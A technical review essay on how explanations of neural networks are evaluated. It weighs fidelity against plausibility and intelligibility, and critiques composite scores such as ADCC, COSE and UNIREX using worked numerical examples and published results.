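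Such claims can answer two different questions. A developer with one model wants to know whether its most faithful explanations are also its least plausible. Someone comparing models wants to know whether those with more faithful explanations also have more plausible ones. The answers can differ, as these invented scores show:

| | Model 1: fidelity | Model 1: plausibility | Model 2: fidelity | Model 2: plausibility |
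|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Method B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Method C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Within each model, plausibility falls by the same amount that fidelity rises, so the correlation is −1. Across all six pairs of scores, the correlation is +0.54 because model 2 scores higher on both. A study that pools several models can therefore report that fidelity and plausibility rise together, even though anyone choosing a method for one model has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

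### The smallest departure from natural images

Zhou and colleagues give the conflict a mathematical form. The cost of an explanation q is KL(q‖p), its divergence from natural images, and they ask which q has the lowest cost among those whose average activation reaches a required level m. The answer is the distribution that their image generator aims for:

q_β(x) = p(x)·exp(β·a(x)) / Z(β)

Z(β) is the average of exp(β·a(x)) over natural images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is 0 if the average of a(x) over natural images is already at least m. Otherwise, β is the value that raises the average to m.

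The proof that no other distribution does better is short. Any q with average activation m satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β·m − log Z(β)

The last two terms are the same for every such q. The first is a divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when q equals q_β.

Suppose that activations for natural images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the required average is 2. Weighting this distribution by exp(β·a) shifts its mean to β without changing its width, so β must be 2. Since log Z(β) is β²/2, the divergence from the natural-image distribution is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2.0 nats, the unit of divergence for natural logarithms. An image drawn from the new distribution is typically e², or about 7.4, times as probable there as among natural images.

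Another way to reach the same average is to keep only the natural images above a threshold. The threshold would have to be about 1.57, which 5.8 per cent of natural images exceed. Each of the remaining images becomes about 17 times as probable as before, so the cost is ln 17.2, or 2.85 nats. The same calculation for other averages gives:

| Required average activation | Lowest possible cost (nats) | Cost with a threshold (nats) |
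|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 5.65 |

The middle column is a frontier, where a method can raise the activation only by moving further from natural images, so the two goals conflict there. A method that uses a threshold is off the frontier and can improve on both. It reaches an average activation of 2 at a divergence of 2.85 nats from natural images, while the best distribution at that divergence would reach 2.39. A comparison of existing methods may therefore show no conflict simply because some of them do poorly on both goals.

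Whether fidelity and plausibility conflict also depends on the definition of fidelity. Zhou and colleagues require a high average activation, which ordinary images do not have. Geirhos and colleagues require a visualisation to activate the same channels as photographs do. By that standard, making a visualisation less like a natural image is likely to make it less faithful as well as less plausible.

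### Thresholds and natural exemplars

Choosing the photographs that activate a unit most strongly is a form of thresholding, and Zhou and colleagues have two further objections to it. Most of the images that pass a threshold only just pass it. In the normal example, about two thirds of them have activations within 0.5 of the threshold, so a random selection would mostly show the weakest images that qualify. (Selecting the top nine photographs avoids this, but shows only the extreme.)

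The selection is also sensitive to the threshold. Zhou and colleagues measure sensitivity with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. When the required average activation is 2, a small increase in it changes the thresholded distribution almost six times as much as it changes q_β.

However, q_β has to reach the required activation only on average, whereas a threshold applies to every image. In the example, 16 per cent of q_β's images have an activation below 1, and 2 per cent fall below the average for natural images. A viewer who sees only four images may be misled by one that hardly activates the unit.

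Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on points in a plane instead of images, so that they knew p exactly. The activation depended on a point's angle, and they adjusted both methods to reach the same average activation.

| Average activation | Distance from p, threshold | Distance from p, q_β | Change after a small increase, threshold | Change after a small increase, q_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
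| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

Both methods moved further from p as the required activation rose, and q_β stayed closer throughout. These results illustrate the theory but are not evidence about people. The paper's results table labels the distance from p "Faithfulness", although the text defines closeness to p as interpretability. Someone collecting scores from published tables could easily count this one as a measure of fidelity instead of plausibility.

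### The test on DINOv3

Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, their sampler, EnergyDPS, also predicts the finished image, calculates which change to the current noisy image would raise the feature's activation in that prediction, and moves the noisy image slightly in that direction. This is slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimisation.

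A comparison of EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer used 100 features of DINOv3, with activations at roughly the same level for all three methods. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes a generator produce strongly activating images. Two automatic scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM, measured image quality. Four people and two AI models then saw four images per feature from each method, without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated them from 1 to 4 for clarity.

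| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| QualiCLIP (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM (higher is better) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Average rating by people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Average rating by GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Average rating by Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Spread of the descriptions (lower is better) | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.251 |

EnergyDPS made much clearer images without losing activation, so the other two methods were probably well short of the frontier. People rated EnergyDPS about one point higher than DiffExplainer on a four-point scale, but the variation in their descriptions, which is the measure closest to intelligibility, was only 5 per cent lower for EnergyDPS. The ratings may partly reflect a preference for attractive images, since people scored images on how visually informative they were as well as on how clearly they showed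 a concept.

The published ratings include no photographs, although the theory's main criticism concerns choosing photographs by threshold. Natural exemplars have also been the hardest explanation to outperform in forced-choice tasks. The study doesn't show whether the raters' clear ideas were right, because nobody had to predict how a feature would respond to a new image.

### Natural images and clear ones

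Zhou and colleagues accept that an image can be realistic without being interpretable, but they still use natural images as the reference because people can inspect them directly and the model under study was built to process them. For data that people cannot read, they suggest measuring closeness to something more understandable. In seismic imaging, this could be maps of underground wave speed instead of the raw recordings.

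Even when the comparison is with natural photographs, an image closer to them isn't always easier to understand. A plain drawing of diagonal stripes would be very improbable among photographs, but most people would understand it immediately. Viewers can also be unsure what a set of natural photographs has in common, as they were with the dataset examples for the feature that responded to diagonal compositions.

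The divergence also depends on how rare a feature is. If a feature is either fully on or off, and every image in its explanation has to turn it on, the lowest possible divergence is −ln r, where r is the share of natural images that turn it on. This minimum is 2.3 nats for a vague feature that is on in one photograph in ten, and 6.9 for a tennis-ball feature that is on in one in a thousand. By this measure the vague feature is more interpretable, although people would find the tennis ball far easier to name. The divergence may help to compare methods on one feature, but it can't rank features by how well people understand them.

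### Methods compared on the same model

Measurements on real networks are mixed on whether fidelity and plausibility conflict for a fixed model. IntActEval gave its highest scores to noisy images, which suggests a conflict, but Gathers and colleagues judged plausibility by eye. When Liu and colleagues trained saliency maps to match human attention, they found a slight conflict in most of their classification tests and agreement in detection.

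In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three saliency methods by automatic scores and by people's opinions and performance. One method was LIME, which covers parts of an image and fits a simple model to the effects. Each of 166 graduates in information technology saw maps from only one method, for 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, participants studied three images with maps and estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified that class correctly. They then predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

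| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Guided backpropagation was best on both deletion and overlap with the object, so fidelity and plausibility agreed on those measures. They disagreed when fidelity was measured by insertion, because Grad-CAM ranked first on insertion and last on overlap. Participants estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM and made significantly fewer wrong predictions with it than with LIME. They trusted all three methods about equally and were equally satisfied with them. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether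 any of the methods helped.

Guided backpropagation's success on the automatic scores is also a reason to doubt those scores. In the study by Gevaert and colleagues, the method failed the randomisation test on all eight datasets, which means that its maps depend little on what the network has learned.

Kares and colleagues then tested whether better map scores were associated with better estimates of accuracy. Two measures mostly behaved as expected. Lower deletion areas were associated with smaller errors for guided backpropagation and LIME, as was greater overlap with the object for guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Contrary to expectation, higher insertion areas were associated with larger errors for LIME. The evidence for all these associations is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because everyone saw the same 12 classes and the analysis accounted for differences between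 participants but not between classes. A class with large, clear objects might produce good scores and also be easy to judge, even if people learned nothing from the maps.

A larger problem is that fidelity tests can contradict each other. Nielsen and colleagues ranked six saliency methods by deletion and by insertion on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The rank correlations between the two orders were −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71. Grad-CAM came first on insertion for every network and last or second to last on deletion. They applied it to the first convolutional layer, although the usual choice is the last. When two fidelity tests give nearly opposite rankings, a plausibility score that agrees with one will conflict with the other. Anyone who claims that fidelity and plausibility conflict should therefore name the fidelity test used and, ideally, show that the conflict holds for several.

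### When good overlap does not help people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether more plausible maps help people more. They asked 320 lay people to decide whether a ResNet-34's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw an explanation. The photographs included ones the network classified correctly, ones it misclassified and adversarial images.

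| Explanation | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most striking object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small area of the image that best preserves the network's confidence. The maps of striking objects came from a different network and contained no information about the classifier, but people did about as well with them on ImageNet as with the two real saliency methods. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with extremal perturbation or the similar photographs than with no explanation.

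For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, people's accuracy correlated at 0.22 with a map's IoU and 0.21 with its pointing-game result. In the other three combinations of method and dataset, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07. Plausibility and usefulness were therefore close to unrelated. A moderate relation could still exist, because the analysis covered only 150 photographs per dataset, and as few as two people judged a given photograph with a given explanation, so accuracy on a single photograph is mostly luck. The task also doesn't measure fidelity, since someone who recognises the bird in the photograph can reject a wrong label without understanding the network.

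### Agreement on text

Lu and Ma make the clearest claim that fidelity and plausibility go together, in a study of text classifiers. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify film reviews, requests to a digital assistant and news posts, then used six attribution methods to rank the words in each text by importance. To test fidelity, they removed or kept the highest-ranked words, much as deletion and insertion do with pixels. To test plausibility, they compared each ranking with one by GPT-4, which saw the text and label but not the classifier. They had checked GPT-4's rankings of reviews and requests against one researcher's and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.86.

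LIME and the Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, did best overall on fidelity. Both work by removing words, which gives them an advantage in fidelity tests that do the same. Both also shared more than 60 per cent of their top four words with GPT-4 on the reviews and requests, but these texts averaged only seven to nine words. Picking four words at random from a text of 7.4 words would give an overlap of about 54 per cent, so 60 per cent is not much better than chance. Across the full rankings, the correlations with GPT-4 were weak.

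GPT-4's own ranking scored well on fidelity. On the news posts, removing the words GPT-4 chose affected BERT more than removing those chosen by any gradient or attention method (0.58 on one measure, against 0.13 to 0.44). BERT presumably relied on much the same words as a person would. If so, even an explanation made without access to the model can be fairly faithful. This agreement shows that the classifiers relied on ordinary cues, and it would disappear for a classifier that had learned a strange one.

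### Comparisons across models

There is less evidence on the second question, whether models with more faithful explanations also have more plausible ones. Nielsen and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-18 with one trained on noisy images and with a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as ranges of possible values. Based on earlier work, they assumed that robust networks, which keep their accuracy when images are altered, produce more plausible maps. On their own fidelity metric, the robust networks had no consistent advantage across six saliency methods and four datasets, three of them medical. The Bayesian network did best with the plain gradient.

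On this evidence, plausibility and fidelity are largely unrelated across models. But the study did not measure the plausibility of its own maps, and its fidelity score may favour networks trained to resist random noise. The score divides a network's accuracy after adding the map by its accuracy after adding random noise. A noise-resistant network keeps more of its accuracy when noise is added, which could lower its score and make its maps look more faithful than they are.

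*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that language models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones, especially on a common-sense task. GPT-4o rated plausibility, while a separate test measured fidelity by altering activations inside each model. Larger models wrote better explanations, so general ability could account for the relation, like the advantage of model 2 in the invented scores. The paper urges caution because it compared few models. Its result doesn't show that the more plausible of two explanations from the *same* model would be the more faithful one.

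### Plausible explanations of flawed models

Some researchers object to rewarding plausibility at all. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that a plausibility score can penalise a faithful explanation for a fault in the model, as it would for the husky classifier that relies on snow.

Wang and Wang demonstrate this with a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. Its score for each digit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so each pixel's exact contribution is its weight times its value. They changed the weight of the top-left pixel so that this pixel contributed most to every digit's score. The change raised all ten scores equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent. But the pointing-game result fell from 100 per cent to 0, because the most important pixel was now in an empty corner.

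The example is less convincing than it looks because the corner pixel adds the same amount to every score. This leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the pixel has no influence on which digit the model chooses, and covering it would have no effect in a deletion test based on probability. The map is faithful to each raw score but misleading about the choice between digits, so a viewer who wants to know why the model chose 7 would be right to find it odd.

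Their second example avoids this problem. They altered photographs imperceptibly so that an untrained VGG-16 network classified almost 100 per cent of them correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent before. Grad-CAM's maps for these images looked much less plausible than its maps for a trained VGG-16. Those maps may still be accurate, since a network with random weights has learned nothing about objects. Grad-CAM would score worse on a plausibility test for the untrained network, even though the two networks had reached their answers in very different ways.

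*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) bases its objection to pursuing plausibility on what explanations are for. People may explain something to teach, to check someone's understanding, to assign blame or to persuade. A plausible explanation serves persuasion, but users of AI want to understand a decision, and being persuaded that it is right does not help them understand it. The paper therefore calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. This extends Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful.

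These are strong objections to plausibility, but they do not apply to intelligibility. Wang and Wang themselves say the goal of explanation is to convey information from machines to people in a comprehensible way. The snow map meets that goal even though it is implausible. It would fail if viewers had no idea what it showed, however faithful it was.

Plausibility can still be useful evidence when researchers already know that a model relies on the features people would expect. For example, if covering the background never changes a classifier's answer, a map that highlights the background is probably wrong. But researchers first have to learn this about the classifier from a test that doesn't use the map.

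Intelligibility can conflict with fidelity too, but for a different reason. Suppose a unit responds equally to cats, car bonnets, lace and handwriting. A picture of a cat is easy to understand but covers only a quarter of what the unit does. A set covering all four would be more faithful but harder to understand, because the pictures have nothing in common. A better visualisation method can't remove this conflict, but a sparse autoencoder might, if it split the unit's activity into four features that people could understand one at a time.

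## Combining the two measurements into one number

Measuring fidelity and plausibility separately gives two rankings of the same methods, which may disagree. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues merge three scores into one because they find separate scores cumbersome to compare. Other researchers have combined other measurements. Few of these composites include any information from people, and the choice of formula can change which method ranks first.

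### ADCC and the map that marks everything

Poppi and colleagues propose a composite score, ADCC, for class activation maps, which are weighted sums of a convolutional layer's channels. Grad-CAM is the best-known method for producing them. Researchers often score these maps by average drop, the percentage fall in the model's confidence when the map masks the photograph.

Poppi and colleagues built Fake-CAM to show how easily a useless map can do well on this test. Its map is 1 at every pixel except the top-left one, where it is 0, so multiplying a photograph by the map changes only that pixel. Across the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, VGG-16's confidence fell by an average of 0.15 per cent with Fake-CAM and by 26.13 per cent with Score-CAM, the best of the real methods. *DANCE* (2020) describes the same weakness in a related fidelity score and avoids it by keeping the same number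 of pixels from every map.

ADCC instead combines average drop with two other quantities. Coherency is the correlation between a photograph's map and a second map, which the method draws after the first map has masked the photograph. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that marks less of the image is less complex. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1, the composite is their harmonic mean:

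ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

These are some of the results for VGG-16, in per cent:

| | Average drop (lower is better) | Coherency | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 | 9.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 | 8.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 | 11.12 |
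| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 | 32.87 |

For Score-CAM, the calculation is 3 / (1/0.938 + 1/0.797 + 1/0.739) = 0.817. Fake-CAM's complexity is so close to 1 that 1/(1 − complexity) is about 50,000, which pushes the composite almost to zero. An ordinary average of the same three quantities would rank Fake-CAM (0.67) above Grad-CAM (0.62), so Fake-CAM's low score depends on using the harmonic mean.

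Fake-CAM is a good reason not to rely on average drop, but it is weaker evidence that a composite is needed, because the ordinary deletion test had already exposed it. Its area under the deletion curve was about three times as large as that of any real method.

A slightly modified Fake-CAM might also score well on ADCC. Suppose the map were 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Its coherency would still be 1 because the map never changes, and its complexity would be 0.5. If halving the strength of the image lowered the model's confidence by 10 per cent, ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73. The map would score well above Grad-CAM on VGG-16, even though it still contains no information about the network.

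ADCC also gives similar scores to very different maps. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's maps were compact but lowered confidence by 33 per cent, while Score-CAM's were nearly twice as complex and lowered it by 9 per cent. Grad-CAM scored 75.3 and Score-CAM 78.1. On the two ResNeXt networks, Grad-CAM scored higher.

No part of ADCC measures plausibility. People may find compact maps easier to read, but Poppi and colleagues did not test this.

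### COSE

*COSE*, by Daroya, Sun and Maji, combines two properties that a saliency method should have: consistency and sensitivity. A consistent method produces the same map when flipping or brightening a photograph leaves the model's prediction unchanged, except that the map flips with the photograph. A sensitive method produces a different map when the prediction changes.

Both use SSIM, a measure of how similar two images are. Consistency is the average SSIM between the two maps when the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction changes, either because the image has changed or because the map comes from an earlier stage of the model's training. Daroya and colleagues prefer these earlier stages to random weights because they occur in ordinary use. The composite is

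COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A method that always produces the same map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A method that produces new noise every time has a consistency close to 0 and a sensitivity close to 1. An ordinary average would give both methods about 0.5, while COSE is close to 0 for both.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on eight models and five datasets. Grad-CAM scored highest overall, at 64.7 per cent, followed by a blurred version of Integrated Gradients at 63.2. Grad-CAM also scored highest in 65 per cent of the settings, but it did badly on photographs of bird species, probably because it marks large areas, while bird species often differ only in small details. With ResNet-50, it scored 44.0 per cent on these photographs, against 60.1 for Integrated Gradients.

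COSE contains no human data either. Daroya and colleagues chose SSIM partly because it reflects human perception, but it compares maps with each other, not with what people expect. A high COSE also doesn't require a map to locate the model's evidence. For example, a method could draw rings around the centre of the image and choose their spacing from the predicted label. The rings would stay the same under flips and brightness changes, and they would change whenever the label did.

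### A composite that includes human judgements

The clearest example of a composite with a human part comes from text. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, trained language models to classify texts and highlight the words behind each decision. They scored each method on three properties:

- Fidelity combines the fall in confidence after removing the highlighted words with the fall after keeping only those words.
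- Plausibility is the overlap with words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label.
- Task performance is how well the model classifies the texts.

These measurements have different ranges, so Chan and colleagues rescale each one by the worst and best results among the methods compared:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

The method averages the rescaled scores within each property, then averages the three results. The formula allows weights, but by default all three properties count equally. Across five datasets, the best version of the method beat the strongest competing methods by an average of 32.9 per cent.

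The results for film reviews show that an ordinary average can conceal differences among the three scores. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives their harmonic mean.

| Method | Fidelity | Plausibility | Task performance | Published composite | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, trained for fidelity and plausibility | 0.362 | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.754 | 0.616 |
| Separate models, trained for both | 0.326 | 0.991 | 0.913 | 0.744 | 0.580 |
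| Separate models, trained for plausibility only | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.667 | 0.069 |
| FRESH, the best rival | 0.732 | 0.305 | 0.899 | 0.645 | 0.521 |

The method trained only for plausibility ranks third of 16 on the published combined score, although removing the words it highlights lowers the model's confidence by just 0.024. With the harmonic mean, it would rank fifteenth.

Averaging can make the fidelity score misleading too. On a set of common-sense questions, a rival method called A2R+P answered only 21 per cent correctly, while most other models answered over 60 per cent correctly. Its confidence hardly changed whether the highlighted words were removed or were the only ones left, so it got the worst possible result on one fidelity measure and the best on the other, for an average of 0.50. Integrated Gradients, applied to a model that answered 64 per cent correctly, averaged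 0.33.

Chan and colleagues also tested plausibility with people. Five annotators read 50 short film reviews with highlighted words and predicted whether the model had classified each one as positive or negative. They were right 41 per cent of the time with A2R+P's highlights, which is worse than guessing, although the method's overlap with human marks was close to the best. Their accuracy rose to 81 per cent with highlights from a rival method, SGT+P, yet SGT+P had the lower composite on that dataset (0.596 against 0.695). Chan and colleagues explain A2R+P's result by saying that it highlighted the words people would choose for the correct label, while its model often predicted the other label. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also report that the model classified 81 per cent of such reviews correctly.

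### Later scores for images

*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) proposes RCAP, a single score for saliency maps that uses an outline of the object. The score is higher when a map's highest values lie inside the outline, and it counts high values outside as noise. The outline reflects what people consider to be the object, but RCAP shares the pointing game's limitation and would count a faithful map of the snow classifier as mostly noise.

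Other recent work keeps the measurements separate. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) argues that no single metric captures the quality of an explanation, and reports faithfulness and localisation separately. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) compares a fidelity score with how much the maps overlap regions that people marked. It concludes that high overlap does not guarantee that a map shows the evidence the network used.

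### Four rules applied to three methods

Suppose three methods have fidelity and plausibility scores on the same fixed scale from 0 to 1. Method A is faithful but implausible, B is moderate on both, and C is plausible but unfaithful.

| | Fidelity | Plausibility | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.436 | 0.330 | 0.20 |
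| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 | **0.574** | **0.574** | **0.55** |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | **0.625** | 0.534 | 0.456 | 0.30 |

The arithmetic mean (half the sum of the two scores) ranks C first. The geometric mean (the square root of their product), the harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum) and the minimum all rank B first.

The rules differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.01 in fidelity always raises the score as much as a gain of 0.01 in plausibility. With the geometric mean, a small improvement in plausibility would raise method A's score 4.75 times as much as an equal improvement in fidelity, because A's fidelity is 4.75 times its plausibility. With the harmonic mean, that ratio is squared, giving 22.6. With the minimum, more fidelity would not raise A's score.

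Using the harmonic mean or the minimum assumes that a picture has little value if either score is close to zero. This is reasonable when the second score measures intelligibility, since nobody can use a faithful picture they can't understand, but not when it measures plausibility, because a faithful map of a flawed model may have to look wrong.

Suppose that, for the husky classifier, the snow map scores 0.9 for fidelity and 0.1 for plausibility, and the dog map scores 0.1 and 0.9. All four rules give the same result when the two scores are swapped, so the snow map ties with the dog map even though only the snow map exposes the classifier's flaw. The harmonic mean, for example, is 0.18 for both. If intelligibility replaced plausibility and both maps scored 0.9 on it, the harmonic mean would rise to 0.90 for the snow map and stay at 0.18 for the dog map.

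### Weights

A researcher who cares more about fidelity can give it a larger weight. In a weighted arithmetic mean with weight w on fidelity, the three methods score:

- A: 0.20 + 0.75w
- B: 0.55 + 0.05w
- C: 0.95 − 0.65w

With a weighted sum, C comes first when w is below about 0.54, and A comes first when it is above. B never comes first because it lies below the straight line from A to C on a graph of fidelity against plausibility, and a weighted sum cannot put such a method first. With a weighted harmonic mean, B comes first for any weight between about 0.32 and 0.83. The choice of rule therefore matters even when the weights can be adjusted.

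Researchers don't agree on what the weights should be. *There is More to Attention* gives plausibility precedence over other criteria, which would mean a low w. Nielsen and colleagues warn that the more reasonable-looking map may misrepresent the features the model uses, which suggests a high w. In the example, the choice between a low and a high w would alone decide between A and C.

The scale of each score also acts as a weight, so equal weights are not neutral. In the UNIREX results for film reviews, task performance ranged over 23 points and one measure of overlap with human marks ranged over 86. After rescaling, one point of task performance counted for as much as 7.4 points of overlap. On the common-sense questions, where the ranges were 44 and 53 points, it counted for only 2.4. Chan and colleagues used the same formula for both datasets, so nobody chose this change in how much a point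 of task performance counted relative to a point of overlap.

### Rescaling by the best and worst entries

Rescaling scores relative to the methods being compared can reverse a ranking when an irrelevant method is added. Suppose that X scores 0.8 for fidelity and 0.4 for plausibility, while Y scores 0.6 and 0.5. We then add a third method that is worse than both on each measurement.

| Third method (fidelity, plausibility) | X after rescaling | Y after rescaling | X average | Y average |
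|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.0, 0.3) | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.75 | **0.875** |
| (0.4, 0.0) | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.50, 1.00 | **0.90** | 0.75 |

In the second row, the third method has a fidelity of 0, which stretches the fidelity range to 0.8, so X's lead of 0.2 becomes 0.25 after rescaling. The plausibility range is only 0.2, so Y's lead of 0.1 becomes 0.5. In the third row, the added method's poor plausibility score has the opposite effect. Nobody would use either of the added methods, but a researcher could make X or Y win by choosing which one to include. The harmonic mean doesn't help, because the ranking reverses in the same way.

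The same thing happens with published data. On the short film reviews, UNIREX's version with separate models scored 0.897 and its version with a shared model scored 0.891. Two weak baselines, DeepLIFT and gradient times input, had the worst results on one of the fidelity measures. Without them, composites recalculated from the published averages put the shared model ahead by 0.873 to 0.870, although neither of the two leading methods had changed. These margins are too small to matter in practice.

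### Fixed anchors and units of measurement

Fixed anchors avoid this problem. The researcher chooses a zero point and a ceiling for each measurement before comparing any methods:

rescaled score = (score − zero point) / (ceiling − zero point)

A suitable zero point is the score of an explanation that contains no information. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) measures fidelity with symmetric relevance gain, which is calculated by removing pixels from a mammogram in order of importance, then in reverse order, and comparing how much more the model's score falls when the most important pixels are removed first. An uninformative map scores 0 because the order makes no difference. For a test with people, the zero point can be their accuracy with uninformative pictures, as in the 2026 control for the forced-choice task. Scores rescaled this way don't change when other methods are added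 to the study.

The ceiling is harder to justify. If X and Y keep their original scale from 0 to 1, their averages are 0.60 and 0.55. If the researcher decides that the highest achievable plausibility is 0.5, X scores 0.8 on both measures, Y scores 0.6 for fidelity and 1.0 for plausibility, and the two tie with an average of 0.8. Fixed anchors stop other methods from affecting the result, but they still determine how much a change in plausibility counts relative to a change in fidelity.

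With the geometric mean, the ceiling doesn't affect the ranking, because multiplying every plausibility score by the same number changes all the composites in proportion. X stays ahead of Y whether the ceiling is 1 or 0.5. But moving the zero point can reverse the order. If the plausibility zero is 0.3 instead of 0, the products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for X and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for Y, so Y moves ahead.

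Anchors also make negative scores possible, since a map can do worse than a random one. The geometric mean of a negative and a positive score isn't a real number, and the harmonic mean can fall far outside the range of the two scores. For example, the harmonic mean of −0.10 and 0.11 is −2.2. If a method has a negative score, it is better to report that it failed that test than to combine its scores.

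Combining scores without rescaling is safe only if they share a unit. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues subtract one fidelity measure from another, which makes sense because both are changes in the same model's confidence. Fidelity and plausibility rarely share a unit. Liu and colleagues, for example, measure fidelity by areas under curves and plausibility by similarity to human attention. If a change to a saliency method raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.01 to 0.08 and the correlation with human attention from 0.40 to 0.70, a simple average would rise from 0.205 to 0.390. The correlation would account for more than 80 per cent of that rise, even though it less than doubled while the insertion area increased eightfold.

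Anchors cannot correct a poor measurement. Fidelity metrics often disagree, and Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics can rank saliency methods unreliably. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes each metric as a choice of comparisons, a way of assessing each comparison and a rule for combining the assessments. A fidelity score is therefore a composite even before it is combined with plausibility.

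### What the combined score hides

Researchers can combine the two scores for each picture and then average the results, or average each score over all pictures and then combine the averages. The two orders can give different results. Suppose half of a method's maps score 0.9 for fidelity and 0.1 for plausibility, and the other half score 0.1 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so their harmonic mean is 0.5. But each map has a harmonic mean of only 0.18, because no map is both faithful and plausible.

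Poppi and colleagues define ADCC for a single image, but their published results match the harmonic mean of the averages across images. COSE can't always be calculated for a single photograph, because a photograph whose prediction never changes gives no information about sensitivity.

Combining the scores for each picture requires enough people to judge each one. Suppose a picture's true fidelity and plausibility are both 0.6, but so few people judge it that its measured plausibility is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. The minimum of the two scores is then 0.5 half the time and 0.6 the other half, and averages 0.55. Using the minimum would therefore tend to make a method tested on fewer people look worse than an equally good one tested on more.

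A composite score can also stay the same while its parts change. Daroya and colleagues found that stronger changes to a photograph's colours or sharpness generally lowered consistency and raised sensitivity, so COSE remained fairly stable.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, argue that separate qualities need separate scores. They imagine replacing a model while keeping the explanation the same. The explanation would be just as plausible, but it might no longer be faithful. If a composite score fell, nobody could tell from it alone whether the cause was the new model or a change in what people found convincing.

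### When the composite becomes the target

Researchers who publish a composite score usually hope that others will try to raise their scores on it. Chan and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its composite score on a separate set of texts. They also trained their models directly on fidelity and plausibility, so some of their lead arises because most competing methods were developed with other goals.

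Training the classifier along with its explanations creates a further problem, because researchers can raise a fidelity score by changing the model to suit the explanation. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues trained a classifier to depend on words highlighted at random. Removing those words lowered its confidence by 0.171, whereas for an ordinary classifier, removing the words chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered confidence by 0.119. The random highlights did worse on the other fidelity measure.

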